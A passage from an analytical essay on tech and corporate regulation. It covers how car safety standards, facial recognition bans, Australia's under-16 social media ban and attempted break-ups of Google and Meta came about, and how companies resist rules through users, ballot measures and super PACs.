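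The Parliament had still not settled its position in late October 2026, so final negotiations with the Council could not begin. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that talks had paused because of disagreements within the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. The two institutions had already reached a provisional agreement on the artificial intelligence part of the package on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). On 19 November, a year after the Commission's proposal, a broad coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification. The French human rights league published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

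## Four proposals that were once outside accepted policy

Famous cases make criticism seem to work more often than it does, because people seldom write histories of campaigns that failed. Suppose critics run 100 campaigns for new rules on companies and 10 of them end in a law. If people remember every success but only one failure in ten, they remember 10 successes and 9 failures, so criticism seems to have worked more than half the time. The histories of nuclear power and privacy law have the same weakness. In February 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that replace workers, and the European Parliament rejected the idea that same month, but hardly anyone studies why it failed.

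Safety standards for cars, bans on facial recognition, a minimum age for social media and the break-up of large technology companies all became famous proposals, so their histories are not evidence of how often criticism succeeds. But their outcomes were very different, and each has a strong explanation other than criticism, so readers can ask what criticism added when other forces were pushing the same way.

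### Safety standards for cars

In the 1950s, American carmakers and most officials blamed road deaths on bad driving. A few doctors and engineers disagreed, arguing that drivers will always make mistakes and that the fatal injuries usually come from a "second collision", when people hit the steering column or the windscreen. Carmakers could prevent many of these deaths with seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse.

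Kenneth Roberts, a Democratic congressman from Alabama, began holding hearings on car safety in 1956. His main achievement was a 1964 law that set safety standards only for cars the federal government bought. He lost his seat that November, but Republicans took five of Alabama's eight House seats that year, mainly because white voters there were angry about civil rights, so his defeat doesn't show that car safety was outside the Overton window.

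Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, had been writing about dangerous car design since 1959. The best-known chapter of his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused General Motors of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make drivers lose control in a sharp turn. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings on car safety earlier that year, with Nader advising his staff. In July, General Motors executives admitted to the senators that the company had made $1.7 billion the year before and spent only about $1 million on safety research.

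General Motors then hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They questioned his friends and former colleagues about his politics, his sex life and whether he disliked Jews. Reporters exposed the investigation in early March 1966, soon after Nader testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee, so it looked like an attempt to intimidate a witness. On 22 March the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in front of the senators and the television cameras.

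The scandal was about the company's behaviour, not how safe cars were. As with the Goldman Sachs emails, people could easily judge that behaviour even if they could not judge the technical question. In The Atlantic that October, Elizabeth Drew quoted a senator who attributed the outcome to his colleagues' outrage that a great corporation had gone after a man for criticising it.

Some law would probably have passed without the scandal. President Lyndon Johnson had called for one in January, and the bill he sent to Congress on 2 March, days before the story broke, would have let the government set standards for cars if the industry's own were inadequate. The act he signed in September, which passed both chambers without a vote against, required the government to set them. The difference between the bill and the act is a rough measure of the scandal's effect, but probably an overestimate, because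 several senators had wanted mandatory standards all along. Nader had also wanted knowing violations to be a crime, but the Senate refused.

The first standards, issued in January 1967, drew heavily on the standards for government cars under Roberts's 1964 law. Kingdon's theory predicts this, since the proposal existed before there was an opportunity to adopt it.

The strongest rival explanation is the number of deaths, which rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 51,000 in 1966. Deaths per 100 million miles driven also rose in those years, from 4.9 to 5.5, after falling for decades. This surely helped, but about 38,000 people had died on American roads in 1941, at more than twice the rate per mile, and Congress did not regulate car design. Johnson's party also had unusually large majorities in 1966 and was passing a great deal of legislation. The deaths and the majorities explain why Congress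 was ready to act on road safety, but of the three, only the scandal explains why a cautious bill became a strict one within six months.

Congress never repealed the act, but individual rules fared worse. 1974-model cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within about a year. The Reagan administration cancelled a rule on airbags and automatic belts in 1981, though the Supreme Court found in 1983 that the administration had not adequately justified doing so. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), describe how the safety agency largely gave up writing new standards and turned to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend in court.

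The agency also tested the Corvair and reported in 1972 that it handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. Nader disputed the finding. If the finding was right, the campaign's most famous accusation was at least exaggerated. The law the campaign helped pass has nevertheless saved many lives.

### Bans on facial recognition

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for identifying faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

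Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named improved their software a lot, which suggests that public criticism can change a product within months. Some of the improvement might have come without the audit, since the technology was advancing quickly. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. That is true, but the US government's standards institute found in December 2019 that many matching programs produced 10 to 100 times as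 many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

The demand for a ban on facial recognition came from people who thought accurate software would be worse than flawed software, because governments could use it to follow anyone anywhere. The scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger called for an outright ban in August 2018, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been campaigning since May against Amazon's sales to police. Audits that found errors supported a different demand, for better software. For a while they also helped the campaign for a ban, because stories of biased software persuaded people who might not have worried about surveillance in general. But the argument about bias gets weaker each time the companies fix their errors.

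In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed the ban, and the board approved it by 8 votes to 1. The police were not using the technology at the time, and the ban did not cover private businesses or the federal authorities at the airport. The board amended the ban a few months later because city employees were violating it by carrying phones that unlock when they recognise the owner's face.

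Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, passed bans that summer. At a congressional hearing in May of that year, leading Democrats and Republicans both said the technology alarmed them.

A year later, on 8 June 2020, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon then suspended police use of its software for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until there was a federal law. George Floyd had died under a Minneapolis police officer's knee on 25 May, and the protests over his death had begun only two weeks before IBM's announcement. *Gender Shades* had been published more than two years earlier, so the protests are a much better explanation for the timing.

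The protesters were mostly demanding changes to how police officers used force, but researchers and the ACLU had spent two years connecting facial recognition with racial injustice, so suspending it was an obvious way for a technology company to respond. Snowden's revelations had helped the GDPR in a similar way. IBM also gave up little revenue, because it sold little of the software. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI made no such promise.

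Boston banned official use of facial recognition later that June. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to many private businesses in September, and Maine passed a strict state law in 2021. Democrats in Congress introduced a federal moratorium in June 2020, but it never came to a vote.

Several of these laws have since expired or been loosened. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission, which it gave the next year. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 and loosened it in July 2022, after a steep rise in murders. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, whose cities had bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

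Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020. A New Orleans politician who could safely support the ban on facial recognition in 2020 had reason to worry about supporting it by 2022. This fits Schattschneider's warning about bigger, unrelated conflicts, since opponents of the ban could defeat the case against facial recognition without refuting it.

In the European Union, a leaked draft from January 2020 showed that the Commission was considering a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places, but the published paper omitted the idea. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all live identification in public. National governments sought and won exceptions for their police. Since February 2025, EU law has barred police from scanning crowds in real time unless they are looking for certain victims or missing people, trying to stop an imminent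 threat such as a terrorist attack, or hunting suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve the scanning first. The law makes no such exceptions to its ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, as Clearview AI had done.

### A minimum age for social media

Most social networks set their minimum age at 13 because a 1998 American privacy law restricts the data companies may collect from younger children, but they rarely checked users' ages. Politicians proposed little more than better parental controls until internal Facebook documents became public.

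In a slide leaked by Frances Haugen, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on the leak in September 2021. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them more often said Instagram helped than harmed. Both claims relied on teenagers' own accounts, which cannot establish how Instagram affected them. The important revelation politically was that the company had studied the question and had not published its findings.

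Haugen wanted regulators to have access to companies' data and wanted companies to be liable for what their algorithms promote. She also encouraged senators to raise the minimum age for social media to 16 or 18. Facebook suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram a week before she testified. Congress has been slower. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have required platforms to protect minors, though not to exclude them. The House did not pass it.

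The psychologist Jonathan Haidt did more than anyone to popularise a higher age limit. In *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, he argued that smartphones and social media had caused the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s, and that nobody under 16 should have social media accounts. His proposal addressed a problem that many parents recognised. A mother may want to keep her daughter off Instagram but give in because all her daughter's friends are on it, and their parents give in for the same reason. With one legal age limit for everyone, her daughter would not be the only one left out.

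The idea of a minimum age for social media predates Haidt's book. Republicans in Congress had proposed a minimum of 16 early in 2023, and Florida's governor signed a law barring children under 14 the day before the book came out. But the book appeared shortly before Australian politicians took up the idea. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that his wife read it and told him he had to do something. He asked a former chief justice to draft a law. News Corp, which owns many of the country's newspapers, was campaigning for an age limit by May 2024. In June the leader of the opposition, Peter Dutton, promised to ban under-16s within 100 days of taking office, and in September the Labor prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a law of his own.

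Parliament passed it at the end of November 2024, after giving the public one day to comment. Support in YouGov's polls had risen from 61 per cent in August to 77 per cent in November, by which time both main parties were already in favour. As with drink-driving, politicians seem to have shaped public opinion as well as responded to it. News Corp was also in a commercial dispute with Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had announced in March that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news.

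Many researchers thought the Australian ban went beyond the evidence, and over 140 experts signed an open letter against it. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) had analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge answered that this average included boys and harmless uses such as watching television, and that the link between heavy social media use and depression in girls was several times stronger. Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in Nature, replied that a correlation of either size could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

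The dispute had little effect on the vote, because voters do not have to wait for researchers to agree. In a report by the news agency AAP, published in The Queenslander as *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), Hannah Jarman of Deakin University says that social media exposes children to harm, but that it is very difficult to prove that the platforms themselves are harmful.

The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and courts could fine them up to A$49.5 million for systemic failures, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*. The law does not punish children or parents. The regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years, and in July 2026 it published the results for the first three months.

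| Under-16s in Australia | Before the law | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The number of children with accounts had fallen by about a fifth, but the number using the platforms had fallen by only about a twentieth. Children who lost an account could often watch without one, borrow a relative's or open another. A 15-year-old told AAP that she got back into Instagram by scanning her mother's identity card, which registered her as a 53-year-old.

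A smaller study in the British Medical Journal tracked 408 adolescents over the same months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that over 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, but rose among those over 16, to whom the law does not apply. If the younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, the law's effect was larger than the slight fall. But with so few people in each age group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

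The parents in eSafety's study felt less pressure to allow social media and were less likely to think that most of their children's friends used it, although actual use had fallen by only 4.4 percentage points. The law may therefore be changing what parents think is normal faster than it changes behaviour, much as the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed what Americans thought others accepted. If Haidt is right that parents mostly give in because other parents do, this change in perception could matter more in the long run than the number of accounts closed in the first few months.

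Enforcement has been slow. By March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, half of the ten platforms covered by the law. The communications minister, Anika Wells, accused them of doing as little as possible because they "want these laws to fail". In its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, eSafety said that it has no "fine-issuing button" and must prove systemic failure in court. A year after the law took effect, eSafety announced the first penalty, A$364,000 against TikTok, for allegedly withholding documents rather than for letting children in. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group, have also challenged the law in the High Court, according to The Next Web.

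Other governments acted before the results were known. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had proposed or introduced restrictions on children's social media use, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Brazil requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts. The United Arab Emirates announced a ban for under-15s in June (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*), and Britain plans one for under-16s (ABC News, 2026, *The UK is banning children's social media use*). But Perrino (2026) finds in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that most governments prefer regulating how platforms are designed to banning children from them.

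Parents' own experience is probably a better explanation for this spread than any particular criticism. Parents in Brazil and the Emirates could see their children up at midnight with a phone without having heard of Haugen. This explains well why support was so broad and why the parties seldom divided over the issue. It explains the timing less well, since teenagers had been spending hours a day on social media for about a decade before any democracy barred them from it. Haugen gave politicians a reason to distrust the companies, Haidt gave them a specific minimum age, and Australia showed that a government could pass such a law and still be re-elected, as Albanese's was in May 2025.

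Australia has since passed a second law, effective November 2027, that requires online services to protect children from harmful content and lets users switch off algorithmic feeds. Labor needed the Greens' votes to pass it because the conservative opposition objected on free speech grounds, so the agreement on keeping children off social media did not extend to regulating its content.

### Breaking up technology companies

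American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T agreed to its own break-up in 1982. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year. Breaking up dominant companies was therefore accepted policy for most of the twentieth century, but it later fell out of favour.

One reason was the consumer welfare standard, which judges and officials had begun to adopt in the late 1970s under the influence of the lawyer Robert Bork. Those applying it usually consider whether a company's conduct raises prices or reduces output. Google and Facebook charge their users nothing, and Amazon is known for low prices, so it was hard to see what they could have done wrong.

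Lina Khan attacked this standard in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, published in the Yale Law Journal in January 2017 while she was still a student. She argued that a company can use low prices to gain power. In one of her examples, Amazon wanted to buy the owner of Diapers.com, which at first refused to sell. Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30 per cent and was prepared to lose $100 million in three months. The owner then agreed to sell, and Amazon later reduced its discounts. Khan thought the government should either prevent platforms from becoming so dominant or regulate them like railways. One way to prevent dominance was to keep platforms out of the markets their own customers compete in.

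Opponents called this "hipster antitrust" and argued that the consumer welfare standard gives judges something to measure. Without it, they said, officials could punish companies merely for being large. They also doubted that shoppers would welcome action against low prices on goods such as nappies.

Politicians took up the idea within two years. In March 2019 Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, proposed breaking up Amazon, Facebook and Google. A House subcommittee chaired by the Democrat David Cicilline, with Khan on its staff, spent 16 months investigating the companies. In October 2020 it recommended that Congress make dominant platforms separate their lines of business. In June 2021 the Senate confirmed Khan to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by 69 votes to 28, with 21 Republicans in favour, and President Biden made her its chair.

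Congress did not pass the main proposals. In June 2021 a House committee approved, by a single vote, a bill to force such separations, but the full House never voted on it. Critics therefore depended on the courts and on laws from 1890 and 1914. By September 2026 the government had tried to break up three businesses and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

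| Case | Filed | What the government wanted sold | Was there an illegal monopoly? | Decision on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | The Chrome browser | Yes, August 2024 | Refused, September 2025 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Instagram and WhatsApp | No, November 2025 | None needed; the FTC has appealed |
| Google, advertising | January 2023 | An advertising exchange | Yes, April 2025 | Refused, September 2026 |

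In the Meta case, Judge James Boasberg found that the company has no monopoly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube, as Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) reports. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012. The FTC argues in its appeal that he should have considered the market as it was in 2020, when the agency sued, rather than at the time of the trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general support the appeal, according to Law360's *FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION v. META PLATFORMS, INC*.

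Courts found that Google broke the law in both cases, but it kept its businesses. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and ordered the company to share some of its data with rivals, which the Department of Justice called "significant remedies". According to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025), new competition from generative AI was a key factor in his decision.

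The advertising case concerned software that sells ad space on other companies' websites. Google ran both the auction exchange and a tool that publishers use to offer their space. The tool had 91 per cent of its market. For years, running both let Google's exchange bid first, or bid last after seeing the winning offer. The government wanted the exchange sold within 12 months, but Judge Leonie Brinkema instead ordered Google to stop these practices and work with rival products. PPC Land (2026) reports that she refused a sale because there was no obvious buyer, appeals would have delayed any relief for years, the market changes too fast to plan for, and small publishers might have lost a tool they use for free. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed".

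Khan's influence on these cases is easy to exaggerate. The Trump administration filed the first two before she joined the FTC, and the search case used much the same argument about exclusive contracts as the government's earlier case against Microsoft. The FTC's case against Amazon, which she brought in 2023, is closer to her own argument. It had not gone to trial as of September 2026. Many Republicans cared less about market power than about what they saw as censorship of conservatives.

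Lobbying by rivals may explain more. Yelp, Microsoft, Oracle and News Corp had complained about Google for years, and they had money, lawyers and evidence that ordinary critics lacked. They also stood to gain, as do the advertising companies Index Exchange and Teads, which have sued Google for damages over the conduct at issue in the advertising case.

But rivals had lobbied just as hard a few years earlier. In January 2013 the FTC closed a long investigation of Google's search results without bringing a case, despite complaints from several of the same companies. The rivals' interests had not changed much by 2020. Critics such as Khan, and the scandals that made technology companies unpopular in both parties, seem to have made officials more willing to act on complaints they had previously turned down. Google's conduct may also have become worse or easier to prove, since some of the practices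 in the advertising case date from after 2013.

The Justice Department sought a break-up of Google under both Biden and Trump, asking for the sale of Chrome in November 2024 and again in March 2025. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for much the same conduct in advertising. When Brinkema ruled a year later, the Commission had not yet decided whether to demand a sale, though its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, had indicated that one might be necessary.

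### What became sayable and what became law

All four proposals became acceptable for politicians to support in public, but in each case the law did less than some politicians were openly asking for.

| Proposal | What politicians could openly demand | What they got | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | Mandatory standards and criminal penalties | Mandatory standards | The law survived, but Congress and later governments removed some rules |
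| Facial recognition | A complete ban on official use | Bans in some American cities and states, and EU limits with exceptions | Virginia and New Orleans retreated, and California's ban expired |
| Social media | No accounts under 16 | A ban in Australia and age limits of various kinds elsewhere | Most Australian under-16s were still users |
| Break-ups | The sale of Chrome, Instagram and WhatsApp | Rules on Google's conduct | Appeals, and trials of Amazon and Apple to come |

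The gap was widest for break-ups. By Lehman's definition, breaking up Google was inside the Overton window by 2025 at the latest, since administrations of both parties had asked a court for it and there is no sign that it cost them votes. But federal judges are not elected. Brinkema had to decide whether a sale would work, and neither Google's unpopularity nor the government's support for a sale could produce a buyer. If Congress had passed the 2021 bill, she might have faced a very different question.

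Congress could regulate cars by itself, the cost was spread over millions of buyers who hardly noticed it, and inspectors could check compliance by testing a few dozen models. Australia's social media ban was just as popular and passed even faster, but it depends on companies checking the ages of millions of users who would rather not be checked. San Francisco's facial recognition ban was easy to obey at first because the police were not using the technology. If we only counted laws, all three would look like equal successes for the critics.

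What politicians can say also affects companies when no law requires them to change. IBM gave up facial recognition voluntarily, and Instagram introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in September 2024, two months before the Australian vote. These decisions may have been attempts to avoid stricter rules, and a company can reverse them whenever political pressure eases.

Talk of breaking up Google may have made the eventual rules look mild. In 2017 an order to end its exclusive search contracts and share data with competitors would probably have seemed a serious defeat, but by September 2025 investors had spent a year wondering whether the company would lose Chrome. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, rose by 45 per cent in the year after Mehta's ruling. Enthusiasm for AI accounts for much of that rise,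 but the company's critics and shareholders both seem to have thought the ruling lenient.

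## How companies resist, and when the public takes their side

Google kept its browser by fighting in court, but companies usually try to stop a rule much earlier, while it is still a bill or a mayor's proposal. According to the theory of quiet politics, they should do this out of public view, because they tend to lose once voters pay attention. Yet some technology companies have sought publicity by telling millions of users about a proposal and asking them to complain to the politicians behind it, sometimes with great success.

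### Customers as allies

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, use the term "platform power" for the political advantage a company gets from its customers' support. Many people both like Amazon and rely on it, unlike their electricity company, which they only rely on, or Lego, which they only like. A politician who threatens a service like Amazon has to worry about its customers, even if the company gives her opponent no money.

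As evidence of this goodwill, they cite a Pew survey from early 2018 in which 56 per cent of Americans thought technology companies should restrict false information online, while only 39 per cent thought the government should. This is weak support for their claim, because someone can distrust government censors and still want strict rules on data or market power.

In their account, users abandon a company when they discover it is working against them, as many Europeans did after Snowden's revelations, or when a dispute makes them think as citizens rather than customers. Uber told Americans it was fighting lazy taxi monopolies, but in Denmark, taxi companies and unions argued that its drivers were evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The largest union hired a comic actor to play "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose mother-in-law in a nursing home explains what the service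 is doing to her care. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left in 2017 after parliament tightened the taxi law.

Culpepper and Thelen mostly infer from the outcome whether people were thinking as citizens or as customers, so this part of their theory could explain almost any result. Their point about where customers live is easier to test in advance. Uber's passengers usually vote in the city where they ride, while Airbnb's guests vote elsewhere. As the theory predicts, mayors in many countries have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. Airbnb responded by lobbying the European Commission, since Europe has far more tourists looking for cheap rooms than Barcelona does.

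Mobilizing users is also less effective against officials who do not need their votes. In 2015 Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free but limited version of the internet. It spent $45 million on publicity and urged users to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company. Elected politicians can resist too. Good Authority describes how Google used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Parliament passed the law in February 2021.

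### The blackout of 2012

The most famous protest in which internet users sided with technology companies was against two American copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Film and music companies wanted to cut foreign piracy sites off from search engines, advertisers and payment services. Opponents said the bills would lead to censorship and could shut down lawful sites.

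On 18 January 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours, Google put a black bar over its logo, and thousands of smaller sites joined the protest. About three million people emailed Congress. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, was already keeping a list of legislators' positions.

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
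| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning against | No such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Few of the new opponents had changed sides. A net 97 legislators left the undecided group, while only 15 left the supporters, including at least six co-sponsors who withdrew. Most of the new opponents had probably never thought much about copyright enforcement, and learned in a single day that supporting the bills was risky. ProPublica's count may overstate the shift, because it relied partly on readers to report new positions, and readers who had just joined a protest were presumably keener to report opposition than support.

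Congressional leaders shelved both bills on 20 January, although ProPublica's Senate count the evening before still showed 37 supporters of PIPA and 22 opponents, according to Neowin. The leaders were apparently responding to how support was shifting, much as people in a threshold model respond to how many others have already moved. The bills were already in some trouble before the blackout, because the White House had criticised them a few days earlier.

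Technology companies don't deserve all the credit for the blackout. Fight for the Future, a campaign group, organised much of the protest, and about 1,800 volunteer editors took part in Wikipedia's decision to close. Big businesses were also on both sides. Internet users overwhelmed a well-connected industry, Hollywood, but the blackout doesn't show that they could do the same to technology companies.

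### Uber in New York and California

In the summer of 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the growth of Uber and similar companies while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed the long waits it said the cap would cause and invited users to write to City Hall. It also ran television advertisements about the drivers who would lose work. Within a week, the mayor had dropped the cap.

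In August 2018 New York's city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences for hire cars for a year. Uber had asked its users for help, as it had in 2015. By then the number of hire cars had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. Uber had more customers in the city than in 2015, so a service's number of users cannot by itself explain when they will protect it. Worse traffic and the drivers' deaths had given the council reasons to act that it had lacked in 2015.

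California's legislature passed a law in 2019 that would have made many drivers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded by putting Proposition 22 on the ballot, a measure to keep drivers as independent contractors with a few guaranteed benefits. They spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and messaged customers through their apps. In September 2020 a poll by the University of California, Berkeley, found 39 per cent of voters in favour, 36 per cent against and the rest undecided. In November about 59 per cent voted for it.

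About 56 per cent of voters approved Alastair Mactaggart's strict privacy law on the same day as the employment measure. If the same people voted on both, at least 15 per cent supported stricter rules for technology companies on data and looser ones on employment. They may have seen no contradiction. The privacy law seemed unlikely to raise prices, whereas Uber and Lyft had warned that fares would rise and there would be fewer drivers. But the largest technology companies also spent very little against the privacy law, so the two results don't show how much of the difference was due to customers' interests and how much to the $200 million spent on the employment campaign.

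### Promises, weak bills and pre-emption

A company without devoted customers can offer to behave better voluntarily. In survey experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes to reduce pollution. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially if every company in the industry had joined.

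Governments may also prefer promises to laws. In the summer of 2026 the White House finished a voluntary scheme for testing AI models before their release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that both safety advocates and sceptics of regulation disliked it. The scheme does not clearly define which models it covers, and it exempts those that anyone can download. Such a scheme may still make a law harder to pass, because opponents can say that the government should first see whether it works.

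If a law seems inevitable, companies can supply a mild one, as Amazon did with Virginia's privacy bill. Earlier, when New York began taxing online sales, Amazon fought such taxes through a similar network, the American Legislative Exchange Council, which is backed by businesses and gives state legislators model bills. Culpepper and Thelen cite research crediting this effort with holding off other states for several years. In California, Amazon spent millions on a referendum against the tax, then called it off when legislators agreed to delay the tax for a year. Amazon eventually had to collect the taxes, but until then it could undercut local shops.

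Pre-emption can free a company from a rule that the public has already backed. Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft forced a vote on the rule in May 2016 and spent more than $8 million, but 56 per cent of voters sided with the city. Both companies then stopped operating there. A year later the Texas legislature put the state in charge of ride-hailing, which cancelled Austin's rule, and both companies returned. By Lehman's definition, fingerprint checks were still inside the Overton window in Austin, but the city's politicians no longer had the power to require them.

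### Are laws passed after scandals bad laws?

Companies also argue that angry legislators write bad rules. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the most serious version of this argument in 2005, writing about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed this law on company accounts in July 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Romano reviewed the research on the law's main corporate governance rules and found little reason to expect them to work. One rule stopped auditors from selling most other services to their clients, although most studies had found that such services did not make audits worse.

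Romano blamed the pressure to act before an election. Legislators had no time to examine the evidence, so they adopted proposals that policy entrepreneurs had been promoting for years. She was describing what Kingdon calls a policy window, but she saw it as a defect. She later proposed, with Dodd-Frank also in mind, that laws passed in a crisis should expire after a few years unless Congress renews them.

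John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in 2012 that calm deliberation would often produce no law. Investors are scattered and usually inattentive, while banks lobby constantly, so reformers have to use a crisis or wait for the next one. An expiry date on a law would give banks a second chance to fight it after the public had stopped watching. Culpepper similarly told Grossmann that scandals "rebalance" policy against entrenched interests.

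Romano and Coffee could both be right, because Romano is asking whether such laws are good and Coffee is asking whether any others would be passed. Romano's criticism also applies to some laws more than others. According to Culpepper and Thelen, California's 2018 privacy act went "from draft to law in one week", whereas European legislators argued about the GDPR for almost three years after Snowden's story broke. A decade after Sarbanes-Oxley, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and could not say whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs.

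Coffee's reply depends on the claim that business would usually have blocked reform without a crisis, which is just as hard to prove. A renewal vote also doesn't have to favour companies if Congress first pays for an independent evaluation, though a well-funded lobby would surely try to influence the evaluation too.

### Crypto money in 2024

Companies can also try to change who holds office. After FTX collapsed, the cryptocurrency industry had little support in Washington. Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz then financed Fairshake, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and their advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. They spent about $40 million of that money on defeating Sherrod Brown of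 Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate's banking committee.

Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by eleven, so he might have lost anyway. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it. Some may have been thinking of Brown's defeat, but Trump's support for the industry also made the law much easier to pass.

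Fairshake's favoured candidates won 53 of 58 races, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who are certain to win. Molly White's *Election results* tracks combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs. In the 2026 primaries for 88 congressional seats, these PACs got the result they wanted in 80, but 28 per cent of their money went to the losing side.

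### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry copied the method but was divided about its aims. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has considerable backing from Anthropic, another AI company. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides were active in state races too.

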